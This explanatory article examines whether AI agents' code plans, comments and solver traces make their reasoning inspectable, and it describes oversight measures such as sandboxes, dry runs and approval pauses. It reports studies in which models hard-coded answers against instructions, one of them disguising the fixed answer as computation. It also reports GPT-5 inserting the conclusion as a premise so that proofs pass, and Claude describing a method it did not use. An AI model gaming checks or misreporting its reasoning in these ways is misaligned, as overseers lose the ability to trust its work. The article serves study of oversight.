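# Does writing plans as commented code make the reasoning of AI agents easier to inspect?

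## What does it mean for an agent to write its plan as commented code?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model, a program trained to continue text, chooses and carries out the steps of a task, such as looking up records, sending messages or moving money. Some agents write those steps as a code plan, which is a program in an ordinary programming language like Python with plain English notes, called comments, between the lines. Software called an interpreter executes the program exactly as written. People who favor code plans argue that they leave a record a person can read and check. This would be important because nobody can yet follow most of what happens inside a large model.

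### How a language model comes to act

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, then software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Models produce both prose and code this way. *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of what code does for language models, gives the standard formula for training, which adjusts the model's parameters Θ to raise the sum of log P(tᵢ | tᵢ₋ₖ, …, tᵢ₋₁; Θ), the log-probability of each token given the k tokens before it. The same formula applies to a line of Python and to an English sentence about that line.

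A model's visible text shows little of the computation that produced it. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a model performs billions of computations for each word it writes. Anthropic's researchers also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked to complete a rhyming couplet, chose a rhyme before it began the second line. So a model can write one token at a time and still follow a plan that doesn't appear in the text.

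On its own, a model only produces text. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the software around the model the "harness". It includes the tools the model can call, its memory, its permissions, and the loop that runs its output and feeds the results back. The harness turns a model into an agent. If the model writes `refund(1042, 5)`, money moves only because the harness passes that text to a payment system.

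One way for the model to arrive at such an action is to first write a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that precedes an answer or action, in ordinary prose. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) shows an example about a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and gets 6 back from a shop. The model wrote that 200 - 132 - 6 = 62 loaves remained. The right answer is 74, because returned loaves add to the stock. A reader can find that mistake in the prose without any code. But no other software executes the prose, so the model has to do the arithmetic as well as describe each step, and it can describe a step correctly but still get the number wrong.

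A single tool call is more exact because it names one function and its inputs. The harness runs it, and the model then produces the next call. If 300 orders qualify for a refund, the agent makes 300 calls, and the rule that picked those orders may not appear in any of them. A code plan includes the rule as a condition inside a loop, and the interpreter applies it to each order. CodeAct, a 2024 agent design, has the model write all its actions as Python for similar reasons. The boundary between tool calls and code is a little soft, since Yang and colleagues count predefined function calls as code too, but a single call still gives a reviewer no selection rule to check.

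### What happens to a comment

In Python, a comment starts with a hash character and runs to the end of the line. According to *Lexical analysis*, a chapter of Python's reference manual, the syntax ignores comments, and "they are not tokens". The manual uses "token" for a unit of the program that the interpreter works with. A language model processes a comment as tokens, like any other text, and uses the comments it has already written when it computes the next line.

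A comment can influence the code the model writes below it, but it has no effect when the code runs.

Gao and colleagues found some early evidence of the influence. They gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, a few worked examples of math problems solved by short programs, and varied how much English those programs contained. Codex solved 59.0% of new problems when the examples had single-letter variable names and no comments, 69.0% when comments were added to those programs, and 71.8% when the examples had descriptive variable names but no comments. English evidently helped the model, whether it appeared in comments or in variable names. ProgPrompt, a robot planner from the same year, also placed comments among a robot's actions.

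Variable names are partly like comments. The interpreter needs a name to find a value but ignores the name's meaning in English, so a variable called `late_orders` can hold orders that arrived early.

### A refund that does not match its comment

Suppose a shop manager asks an agent to refund the shipping charge on every order that is more than 10 days late, and the model writes this:

```python
# Refund shipping on orders more than 10 days late
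for order in orders:
    if order.days_late >= 10:
        refund(order.id, order.total)
```

The shop has three late orders.

| Order | Days late | Total | Shipping | Refund the comment implies | Refund the code pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | $40 | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| B | 10 | $60 | $5 | $0 | $60 |
| C | 14 | $80 | $5 | $5 | $80 |
| All | | | | $5 | $140 |

The program contains two mistakes. The symbol `>=` means "at least", so an order exactly 10 days late qualifies when it should not. The program also refunds the order's total instead of the shipping charge. The shop would have paid $10 with only the wrong symbol and $80 with only the wrong amount, but with both it paid $140. A test that used only orders A and C would not have revealed the wrong symbol, because `>=` and `>` give different results only at exactly 10 days.

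Asking whether this plan is "transparent" conflates four relations. The refund program does well on one and badly on another, and the other two remain open.

The comment and the code disagree in two places, and anyone who knows a little Python can see this by comparing them, without access to the model. The comparison does not show which one is wrong. If the shop's actual policy were a full refund from the tenth day, the code would be right and the comment wrong. To find out, a reader has to check the manager's request. Either the comment or the code can go wrong in the translation step, where the model turns a request into a program. They can also both be wrong in the same way, in which case they will agree with each other.

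The shop lost money because the interpreter did what the program specified. The execution trace, a record of the program's calls with their inputs and outputs, would show one refund of $60 and one of $80.

It is much harder to establish how the code relates to the model's internal computation. The model may have represented the 10-day limit correctly internally but written `>=` because `>= 10` is common in the programs it was trained on, or it may have represented the rule as "10 days or more" from the start. Both would produce the same program, the same trace and the same $140, so a researcher would have to experiment on the model, not just read the code, to tell them apart.

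The comment may have guided the model's internal computation as it wrote the loop, or it may only paraphrase the manager's request and have had little effect. If someone corrected the comment to read "refund the full total on orders 10 or more days late", it would match the code completely, but the reader still wouldn't know why the model wrote that code.

A model can give a sensible explanation that misdescribes its own computation. When Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found that one path estimated the sum roughly while a parallel path worked out the last digit exactly. Asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which gives the right answer but is not what the model had done. The researchers caution that their technique captures only a fraction of the total computation, even on short prompts, but that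 fraction is enough to show the mismatch. Comparing a comment with its code would not reveal such a mismatch, because a comment about carrying the 1 would accurately describe a line of code that adds by columns.

### Inspectable, faithful, plausible

A trace is inspectable if a reader can use it to find out what the agent did and whether that was right. The refund program meets this standard if the reader also has the shop's policy, because the two payments appear in the trace and the faulty condition appears in the code.

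The other two words, "faithful" and "plausible", describe explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's output, and plausible when it convinces people. An explanation can be either one without the other. The comment in the refund program is very plausible because it is short, sensible and close to what the manager asked for, but nobody can tell from reading it whether it is faithful.

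Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The judge would at least be suspicious of an explanation that looked like nonsense.

They also argue that human approval cannot establish faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. If ten reviewers find a comment clear and convincing, that shows only that it is plausible. This matters for language models because developers tune them on human preferences, which *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests may conflict with faithful self-explanation. The paper offers this as a conjecture, though a reasonable one, because the people who rate answers see the explanation but not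 the computation.

Jacovi and Goldberg regard perfect faithfulness as practically unattainable because any explanation simplifies what it explains. They propose judging faithfulness by degree, asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model and kind of task. That degree is still difficult to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, points out that researchers rely on indirect tests because they cannot observe a model's decision process directly. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

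### Where the practice came from

Code plans of this kind took shape in late 2022, when two groups published nearly the same idea. Gao and colleagues called theirs program-aided language models, and Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) introduced theirs in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. Both groups wanted to improve accuracy, because models of the time could often break a word problem into sensible steps but then get the arithmetic wrong. Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that if a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, it will get a chain of 50 additions right less than 1% of the time (0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005). They had the model write the steps as a program and used a Python interpreter to do the calculation.

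Program of Thoughts raised Codex's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, to 71.6%, from 63.1% with a chain of thought in prose. On FinQA, which asks questions about financial reports full of large numbers, the scores were 64.5% and 40.4%. In later tests with GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model from 2023, the gap on GSM8K shrank to 97.2% against 92.0%, while on FinQA it was still 74.0% against 58.2%. Developers have long since replaced both models. These results explain why people started writing plans as code, but they aren't evidence about whether anyone finds such plans easier to check.

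The two groups treated comments differently. Gao and colleagues wrote the reasoning steps as comments so that the interpreter would skip them, but for the math problems they left comments out after finding that they added nothing to well-chosen variable names. For Chen and colleagues, comments were a problem. When they asked for a program without supplying worked examples, the model could fall back on writing its reasoning in comments instead of in the program. They lowered the probability of the hash character, which starts a comment, and performance improved greatly. Reasoning written in comments is still a chain of thought in prose, because the interpreter doesn't run it.

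Chen and colleagues also sorted 198 failures on TAT-QA, another set of financial questions, by cause. In 47% the program had picked up the wrong values, in 33% the logic was wrong, and in 15% both were. They judged the program's answer to be correct after all in the remaining 5%. The refund program belongs roughly with the 15%, because it takes the wrong amount from the order and applies the wrong condition. Being able to sort failures like this is an advantage of code. But the researchers knew from the answer key which programs had failed, whereas someone reviewing a refund program would first have to notice that something was wrong.

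### The case for code

The argument that code plans are good for human oversight developed alongside these methods. Its most persuasive part is Yang and colleagues' claim that every line of code is explicit and clearly defined, whereas natural language is free in form and often ambiguous. The refund example supports this. "Late" in the English comment might mean late against the promised date or against the usual delivery time. The code has to name a particular field, `days_late`, and `>= 10` has exactly one meaning. A reviewer can find the mistake because the code is this specific.

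A program also breaks a task into steps whose results a reader can inspect one by one. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) answers questions about images by writing Python. Shown a picture of children and muffins and asked how many muffins each child can fairly have, it wrote a program that finds the muffins, finds the children and divides the number of muffins by the number of children. The trace shows 8 muffins, 2 children and an answer of 4. If the answer had been wrong, a reader could have checked which count was off, which is impossible with a single neural network that goes straight from picture to answer. However, the function that finds muffins is itself a neural network, and the trace doesn't show how it found the eight.

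Surís and colleagues claim that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". (Faithful Chain-of-Thought, a 2023 method that also hands a generated program to a solver, has a similar claim in its name.) They were comparing their system with earlier ones that used trained neural networks even for logical steps such as comparison, and those networks did not reliably perform the functions their designers had assigned to them. Python's division operator does divide, so the code accurately describes the action, at least for steps the interpreter executes itself. The guarantee does not cover the earlier computation in which the model interpreted "fair" as an equal split and wrote a division. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating a developer's statement that a model is inherently interpretable as a claim to be tested, and that advice seems right here too.

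More recent proposals aim to show reviewers which steps are uncertain. *NormCode* (2025) describes a planning language, halfway between English and code, that separates the steps a language model performs from those that only move data around by fixed rules. This is a sensible design because it lets auditors concentrate on the steps that might produce different results if run again. The paper calls the resulting plans "auditable by construction", but again, this doesn't show that auditors catch more errors in them.

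The claim that people can read code matters most for oversight, but it is the weakest part of the case. Yang and colleagues define code as any formal language that machines can execute and humans can interpret, and they exclude binary machine language because humans cannot interpret it. Readability is therefore part of their definition rather than a finding. Later in the survey, which focuses on the benefits of code, they concede that many agent systems still plan in natural language, probably because it gives people reasoning steps that are easier to interpret.

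Fu and colleagues make the most recent and most ambitious version of the case. They say that code is executable, inspectable and stateful (it keeps a record of progress from one step to the next). By "inspectable" they mean that the harness can read, store and act on the trace, which it can do even if the trace runs to a million lines and no person reads it. They also state that a model's internal reasoning is not code, and that code exposes only selected aspects of it to inspection.

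Comments put natural language back into the plan for human readers without changing what the code does. They are the easiest part of the plan to read, but the interpreter never executes them, so they can differ from what the program will do. A manager who knew no Python and read only the English comment in the refund program would have expected to pay $5.

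## What does running the code guarantee about the answer?

A model's chain of thought in prose can be sensible and still have no bearing on its answer. In one case, a model correctly reasoned that a hummingbird weighs much more than a pea and then gave the opposite answer. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) used examples like this to argue that the model should not produce the final answer. They had it write a program with comments, which other software ran to get the answer. They make the strongest claim anyone has made for plans of this kind, that this method guarantees the program is a faithful explanation of the answer.

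### A solver computes the answer

Suppose 3 cars are in a parking lot and 2 more arrive. In the translation step, the model writes comments that split the problem into smaller questions: how many cars there were at first, how many arrived, and how many there are now. Each comment also lists the earlier questions it depends on and the supporting words from the problem. The model writes a line of code below each comment. A solver, software that derives a result from a formal program by fixed rules, then skips the comments, runs the code and returns 5.

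The programming language depends on the task. Lyu and colleagues used Python for arithmetic and dates, and Datalog, a language of facts and rules, for some general-knowledge questions. For robot tasks, the model wrote only the goal, in a planning language, and a planner worked out the actions.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has a compact notation for systems of this type:

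p ~ G(· | x),  e = S(p)

The model G samples a program p for the request x, and the solver S turns p into a result e. The model may write a different program each time it gets the same request, but a deterministic solver always returns the same result for the same program. So p contains everything S used to produce e. If the answer is wrong, then barring a bug in the solver, the mistake is in p, where a reader can look for it. A prose chain of thought may not contain the mistake that led to a wrong answer.

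The guarantee is sound, but it covers only the step from the program to the answer. Lyu and colleagues say that the translation from question to program is "still opaque" and that they don't claim to explain how the model does it. So the program, which the language model writes, has no faithful explanation in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

The guarantee doesn't cover the comments either. The main experiments didn't require them to agree with the code, so a comment about 2 arriving cars could appear above a line that sets the number to 20. In a side experiment on math problems, the researchers tested rules about how the questions in the comments and the variables in the code should depend on one another. They estimate that between 1.0% and 8.9% of the original outputs broke at least one rule.

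### Programs that only state an answer

Here are two programs for the parking lot.

```python
cars_begin = 3
cars_arrive = 2
answer = cars_begin + cars_arrive
```

```python
answer = 5
```

Both programs run and give 5. Each is an exact account of how the interpreter got its result, so the guarantee holds equally well for both. But the model worked out the 5 in the one-line program outside the program, and the interpreter only copied it. If 4 cars arrive instead, a reader can edit one line of the longer program and get 7, whereas the one-line program has no line for arrivals.

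Many programs fall between these two. In one worked example that Lyu and colleagues gave their model, the question is whether "Sam Darnold passed the puck" is plausible. The program sets the player's sport to "football" and the action's sport to "hockey", then tests whether they match. The model has to do the hard part, supplying the facts, and the interpreter only makes a trivial comparison. The program is still useful because a reader can look up each fact separately.

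Some models hard-code answers in this way even when told not to. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, Adikari and Herath (2026) tested Gemini Flash 3, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 992 puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of math problems with single numeric answers. The models had to write a Java method for each puzzle, submit their first attempt and leave known answers out of the code. Of the 7,593 methods they wrote, 2,913 (38.4%) did not compute the value they returned. The researchers could compare 1,843 of these fixed values with a published answer, and only 92 matched, so most were not remembered answers.

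For 792 puzzles, GPT-5.4 mini used a function that multiplied the puzzle's number by 97, added 13 and scrambled the result in a loop. The function never used the puzzle's content and never returned a right answer. Reviewers can often spot a bare number, but this function is harder to notice. A quick reader, or a program that searches for hard-coded numbers, could easily mistake it for real working.

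The rate of hard-coding ranged from 4.7% to 87.0% across eight combinations of model, coding tool and prompt. Many of the puzzles are very difficult, and the models had only one try. The 38.4% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent would hard-code an answer on an ordinary office task, but it does show that code can run without computing the answer it outputs.

More capable models have also written answers directly into their programs. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan et al., 2025) tested six models on writing programs to solve scheduling problems, trip plans and logic puzzles. Four were reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they respond. These models often started solving the problem there instead of working on the program. In one case, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 worked out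 an itinerary and then wrote a program that contained the finished itinerary, with no constraints and no search.

The itinerary from such a program is easy to verify, although the program doesn't show how the model chose it. Amonkar and colleagues say that a practitioner would have no way to interpret or verify such a program, but they scored each plan themselves against a list of constraints they had written by hand. Anyone with a similar list could do the same, though they would need a new one for each trip.

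### Facts the solver takes as given

In another of Lyu and colleagues' worked examples, the question is whether a pear would sink in water. The Datalog program sets the pear's density at 0.6 grams per cubic centimeter and water's at 1, and it defines the answer as yes only if the pear is denser. The solver compares the two numbers and returns no. If the model had written 6 instead of 0.6, the solver would have returned yes just as reliably.

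False facts can also lead to a right answer. When asked whether Karachi was "a part of Alexander the Great's success", Codex, which Lyu and colleagues used in most of their experiments, correctly answered yes, but one of its steps read "Pakistan includes Pakistan, Afghanistan, and India." Lyu and colleagues found this while studying how human raters judged the reasoning behind correct answers. They point out that bad reasoning often reaches the right answer by luck on yes-or-no questions.

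They still call the explanation faithful by their definition, because the answer followed from what the model had written, but a faithful explanation in this sense can be false. Someone overseeing an agent can at least read the false sentence about Pakistan. However, they need to know some geography to spot the error, and a correct final answer gives them little reason to check.

### What the solver does for accuracy

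Lyu and colleagues compared their method with a prose chain of thought on ten datasets. The scores below are for Codex when it always picked the most probable next token.

| Dataset | Task | Prose chain of thought (%) | Program and solver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school math | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| SVAMP | Grade-school math | 77.3 | 83.4 |
| MultiArith | Grade-school math | 96.5 | 98.8 |
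| ASDiv | Grade-school math | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice algebra | 42.1 | 47.2 |
| SayCan | Robot errands | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| StrategyQA | General knowledge, yes or no | 72.5 | 63.0 |
| Date Understanding | Working out dates | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Sports Understanding | Plausible sports sentences | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| CLUTRR | Family relationships | 48.5 | 58.9 |

The program did better on nine of the ten. To find out how much of this came from the solver, the researchers ran an ablation in which Codex still wrote the program but then predicted the answer itself. They report that accuracy fell by 50.8 points on GSM8K, 22.9 on Date Understanding and 19.4 on CLUTRR, whereas removing the comments did serious damage only on CLUTRR. (The scores in the paper's appendix imply slightly different falls of 23.7 points on Date Understanding and 18.0 on CLUTRR.)

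Without the solver, Codex got only 21.5% on GSM8K, compared with 63.3% using a prose chain of thought. This is likely because prose reasoning works out each number along the way, while a program can name quantities throughout without giving their values. Codex then had to do all the arithmetic at once.

Accuracy on SayCan rose by 2.9 points without the solver, or by 1.0 according to the appendix. The test has only 103 errands, so the difference is three errands or one. The answer to a SayCan problem is a list of robot actions that closely follows the steps already in the program, so the solver has little to do.

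The clear failure is StrategyQA, where the 63.0% score is slightly below the 63.9% that Codex got with no written reasoning. Lyu and colleagues examined 70 questions that the prose method got right and the program got wrong. In 29% of them, the Datalog was invalid, probably because Codex had seen little of that language in training. In another 24%, the model kept generating questions without stopping. When the original question was whether potatoes are native to Europe, the generated questions moved from the Andes to South America to the Earth, and eventually to the "Omniverse" and the "Hyperverse".

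Most of the other failures involved irrelevant questions, bad reasoning or wrong facts. A few were simple reversals. In one, the comment correctly said that *The Lucy Show* and *JAG* were different television series, but the code declared them to be the same. The solver returns an error for invalid Datalog, but it runs a reversed fact normally. The researchers add that StrategyQA is often hard because of the facts it requires, which a solver cannot supply.

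OpenAI withdrew Codex in March 2023, and the advantage in accuracy has not held up well since, at least for planning and logic puzzles. In Amonkar and colleagues' tests, which included GPT-5, writing a program did worse than solving the problem directly in 15 of 24 pairings of model and dataset according to the paper's abstract, though the counts in the body add up to 16. Programs were also less accurate on harder problems. In 10 of 12 pairings, accuracy on the fifth of problems with the most constraints was less than half the accuracy on the fifth with the fewest. The people who proposed code plans in 2022 wanted better answers, but for tasks like these, the better reason to use a solver now is that it leaves a program to inspect.

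### Answers that bypass the solver

The guarantee also applies only if the solver's result is the final answer. On AQuA, the solver produces a number, and the language model then picks the multiple-choice option closest to it. The guarantee doesn't cover this step, although it is an easy one.

The gap is more serious when the code fails to run. *KG2Code* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, by writing Python. The system uses the program's result if it runs, but if it crashes, the system takes the answer from the program's last comment, such as "length: 2". The paper describes this as giving "weaker faithfulness guarantees", which understates the problem, because such an answer is just the model's own prediction. A user who sees only the number 2 can't tell whether it came from running the program or from the comment.

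*FLARE* (Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) removes the solver in order to handle questions like "Do all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good?", which are hard to express in strict code. The model writes a plan, then a program in the logic language Prolog, then an imitation of the record Prolog would produce when searching for an answer. The model bases its final answer on this imitation, so the program doesn't have to run, and there is no longer a guarantee that the answer follows from the code.

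The researchers instead measured faithfulness by degree. They ran the programs in real Prolog afterwards, discarded those that failed, and scored how closely the model's imitation of each search matched the real one. They also looked for facts that appeared in the imitation but not in the program, and treated these as hallucinations. Models with higher faithfulness scores tended to be more accurate. The measure helps find inconsistencies, but a close match shows only that the model predicted Prolog's behavior well.

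FLARE has a practical advantage with models that aren't specialized in code. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose model from Meta, Faithful Chain-of-Thought scored 0 on six of nine datasets, including GSM8K. The zeros suggest that the programs were not running at all. FLARE reached 72.7% on GSM8K with the same model, though a plain prose chain of thought got 85.2%.

### When the program answers a different question

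Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *LOGIC-LM*, also had a model translate problems for a solver, but they worded their guarantee more cautiously, calling the reasoning "guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct". This wording is better for someone who has to rely on the answer, because whether the answer fits the question depends on the translation. Lyu and colleagues' guarantee needs no such condition because it connects the program to the answer.

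Logic-LM tries to improve bad translations by sending the solver's error messages back to the model, which revises the program. This can only help with mistakes that cause an error message. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) lists small mistakes that can make a solver return the wrong verdict. A model may translate "like" in one sentence and "likes" in another as separate relations, drop the symbol for "all", or add a premise that is not in the problem.

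Researchers therefore often report both how many programs run and how many of those give the correct answer, as *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) does. The second figure can still overstate how many translations are correct, because a wrong translation can produce the expected answer. For example, if a problem requires a number greater than 5 and the model writes "less than 5", a solver that checks whether such a number exists will return "yes" in both cases.

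*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of mistake by comparing each translation with a reference translation. Two sets of conditions are equivalent if no case satisfies only one of them, and a solver can check this. The refund program would fail this test because of orders exactly 10 days late.

Of 950 translations that models had written for 197 problems, 260 ran and gave the expected verdict but were not equivalent to the reference. The researchers had already excluded programs that failed to run, so this is not a general error rate. The solver's verdict cannot identify the 260, because any score based only on the verdict rates a right and a wrong translation equally when both produce the same one.

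Singh and colleagues trained a language model to read the problem and the program together and judge whether they matched. Given one correct and one incorrect translation, it would rate the correct one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model is a good detector, but it outputs a probability, so a user who relies on it has only an estimate of whether the translation is correct, even though the solver's step is guaranteed. The training also depended on reference translations, which can miss part of a problem's meaning.

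A stricter solver doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate and prove 303 logic problems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. When the models did both jobs in one pass, 87–99% of their outputs passed Lean's checks, and the researchers found no systematic cheating. The models usually reported failure when they couldn't find a proof. These results are reassuring, but the researchers warn that they may have missed some cases.

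The results were worse when the researchers split the work into two stages and told the models not to change the translation while writing the proof. Over three runs, GPT-5 added its own premises in 107 cases. The researchers analyzed 105 of these, and in 59 the added premise was the conclusion itself, which is the logical equivalent of writing `answer = 5`. Added premises are at least easy to detect by comparing the premises before and after the proof.

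DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed the premises at that stage, but it sometimes mistranslated them at the start. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question was whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 left Tokyo out and wrote a premise identical to the conclusion. The proof was then trivial, and Lean accepted it. The language model judge missed the mistranslation, and comparing the two stages could not have revealed it because the premise was the same in both.

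Knowing why a translation went wrong would help prevent the next mistake. For *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025), two Lean experts examined 100 formal statements written by models and separated errors in understanding the problem from errors in expressing it formally. Experts can make sensible guesses about which kind of error occurred, but the statement alone often fits both explanations, as `>=` did in the refund program.

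Amonkar and colleagues examined 80 failed attempts by GPT-5 and Qwen3, an open-weight Chinese model, and found that most contained a wrongly defined constraint, such as a meeting time copied incorrectly from the problem. The solver has no record of the original request, so it returns no error.

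## What can be checked in the code an agent writes?

A math problem gives the model everything it needs to write a complete program, but an agent usually starts with less information. If a manager asks for refunds on late orders, the agent may have to look at a few orders before it knows how the shop records delivery dates, and what it finds affects what it should do next. Most agents therefore write some code, run it, read the result and write more. What a reviewer can check depends a lot on when the agent writes each piece.

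### Plans that grow during the task

The simplest version of this loop is CodeAct, which Wang, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024). The model receives an observation, either a message from the user or the output of earlier code. It may reason in prose before writing Python code. The interpreter runs the code, and the output, including any error message, becomes the next observation.

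For the refund job, the agent might write one piece of code to list the fields in an order, another to count the late orders and a third to pay the refunds. A reviewer could read each piece if the harness paused before running it, but the agent won't have written the payment code yet when the reviewer reads the first piece. After the task, the reviewer has all the code and outputs in order, which is a good record of what happened but comes too late to stop a payment.

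Wang and colleagues had agents act through code to improve their performance. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 74.4% through code, 53.7% through text commands and 52.4% through JSON, a rigid data format. It averaged 5.5 turns with code, compared with 7.6 or 7.7 with the other formats. Fewer turns give a reviewer fewer pieces to read, although each piece does more. Code did best or tied for best with 12 of the 17 models tested, all now long out of date.

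ReCode (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the reviewer an outline earlier. The harness wraps the whole task in one function, `solve(instruction, observation)`, and the model expands it into code. Some lines are actions that the environment can carry out immediately. Others call placeholder functions, which have a name but no code yet. The harness works through the lines in order. When it reaches a placeholder, it has the model write the code for that function, which may contain more placeholders. The process ends when only actions are left, and a limit of 10 levels prevents it from going on forever.

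One task was to put two alarm clocks in a dresser in a simulated house. The model first wrote commented code that called `find_and_take` for a clock, then `run('go to dresser 1')`, then `put_in`, and repeated the sequence for the other clock. A reader can see from the start that the plan is to fetch and store one clock at a time. But the reader can't see how the agent will search the house until execution reaches `find_and_take`, when the lines above it have already run.

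When the model expands a placeholder, ReCode gives it the function's name and inputs and the current variables, but not the history of the run. This helps a reviewer, because anything the model carries over from an earlier step has to be in a variable the reviewer can look up.

ReCode averaged 60.8 out of 100 across simulated household, shopping and science tasks with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. CodeAct averaged 43.9, and ReAct, an older design that alternates prose reasoning with single actions, averaged 47.4. With the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1, ReCode's lead over ReAct was smaller, at 69.2 to 66.4. Yu and colleagues say performance can be inconsistent, largely because models have trouble keeping to the required format.

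### Code in current products

Companies that sell agent software have adopted code plans mostly to save money and time. Varda and Pai, in *Code Mode*, a September 2025 post from the internet company Cloudflare, argue that models write code better than they call tools because their training data contains millions of real programs and few real tool calls. Their system turns each tool's description into a programming interface and gives the model a single tool that runs code. Two months later, Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools) recommended a similar approach. In its example, an agent that loaded only the tool descriptions it needed used 2,000 tokens instead of 150,000.

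Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* documents a product feature that lets Claude call tools from code it writes. In one example, Claude checks the expenses of 20 employees with a single script that makes all 20 lookups and returns only the people who are over budget. The developer receives the script and a record of each call, with a field that links the call to the code that made it. A reviewer can therefore see both the calls and the rule for selecting people, which might not appear if Claude made each call separately.

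The model receives less information than it would from ordinary tool calls, because the script returns only its final output. If one employee's records contained an obvious data error and the script returned only names and totals, Claude could not detect the error. A developer who kept the intermediate results could still find it.

The savings depend on the task. In Anthropic's internal tests, the feature cut billed input tokens by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools and did not change accuracy. On customer-service tasks with only one or two calls per turn, it cost about 8% more and did not change scores.

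OpenAI also returns the program's JavaScript code to the developer. However, OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends direct tool calls by default for anything that changes data or needs approval, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary". Under that advice, a program would pick out the late orders and the model would then request each refund separately. This division is sensible because code helps a reviewer most with checking the selection rule, and mistakes cost money at the refund step.

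### Checks before the program runs

Before Python runs a program, a parser converts the text into a tree of loops, conditions and function calls, or rejects it if the grammar is wrong. Ordinary software can search that tree and list the functions the program calls, and it can check a million programs the same way. The list may be incomplete unless the system forbids programs from building function names while they run, which Python allows. With a prose plan, a person or another language model would have to judge whether "take care of the late orders" includes paying anyone. The faulty refund program parses without error, and the only function on its list that affects the outside world is `refund`.

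Types allow a few more checks. A type is a kind of value, such as a number or a date, and the interfaces that Code Mode generates specify which types each tool accepts. A type checker would reject a program that passed a customer's name as the amount of a refund, but it would miss the error if the program used `order.total` in place of the shipping charge, because both are amounts of money. More elaborate types can also restrict where information goes. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) applies such types to code that agents write, and the model has to try again if its program fails to compile.

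A permission list limits what the code can reach. Varda and Pai run each program in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access, which the program can reach beyond only through tools the developer has connected. The sandbox doesn't contain the passwords for those tools, so the program can't leak them. Anthropic's version has a setting that specifies which tools a script may call, but according to its documentation, Claude is "guided" to follow the setting, which sounds weaker than a block. The refund agent needs permission to make refunds, so a list of allowed tools would not have stopped it from refunding too much.

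A dry run would have been more useful. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) proposes testing a finished program on made-up inputs, with simulated responses in place of a real website. If the shop had tested its program on orders A, B and C, it would have seen refunds of $60 and $80 before any money moved. This is probably the best of these checks for a manager who can't read Python, because it shows results instead of code. But somebody has to think to include an order exactly 10 days late.

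### Checks during and after the run

An assertion is a line that stops the program if a condition is false. The shop could put one just before the payment:

```python
assert payment <= order.shipping
```

The faulty program would reach order B, compare $60 with $5, and stop before paying anyone. But a model that had misunderstood the request could also write `payment <= order.total`, which would allow every mistaken refund. So it is better for the shop to write the assertion itself, inside the `refund` function, where it applies to every program. OpenAI similarly advises developers to check the inputs and permissions of each call in their own application, even when the call comes from a program.

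A harness can also stop the program and wait for a person. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes one such system. The software gives each run an ID, numbers each call, and logs the call's inputs and usually its result. When the code reaches an action that needs approval, the software ends that pass, and the application can show a person the pending action and its inputs. For order B, the pending action would be a $60 refund. If the person approves, the same code runs again from the top. The software supplies the logged results for calls that have already happened, so it doesn't pay anyone twice.

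Replay also checks the record. Each call must match the log in tool, inputs and order, or the run ends with an error. A program that depends on the current time or a random number may fail this test unless it saves the value during the first run. A successful replay shows that the code produces the logged calls, but it doesn't show whether those calls were right, since replaying the refund run would give the same $140.

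Cloudflare's log can be incomplete because developers can have the system repeat certain large lookups instead of storing their results. The log then lacks the data the program originally received. By default, the system also keeps only about 50 finished runs. It can try to undo a run by reversing its actions, but only where the developer has written a way to reverse them. It marks the run "rolled back" if at least one action was reversible, so other actions, such as refunds, may still stand.

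### CaMeL and the origin of each value

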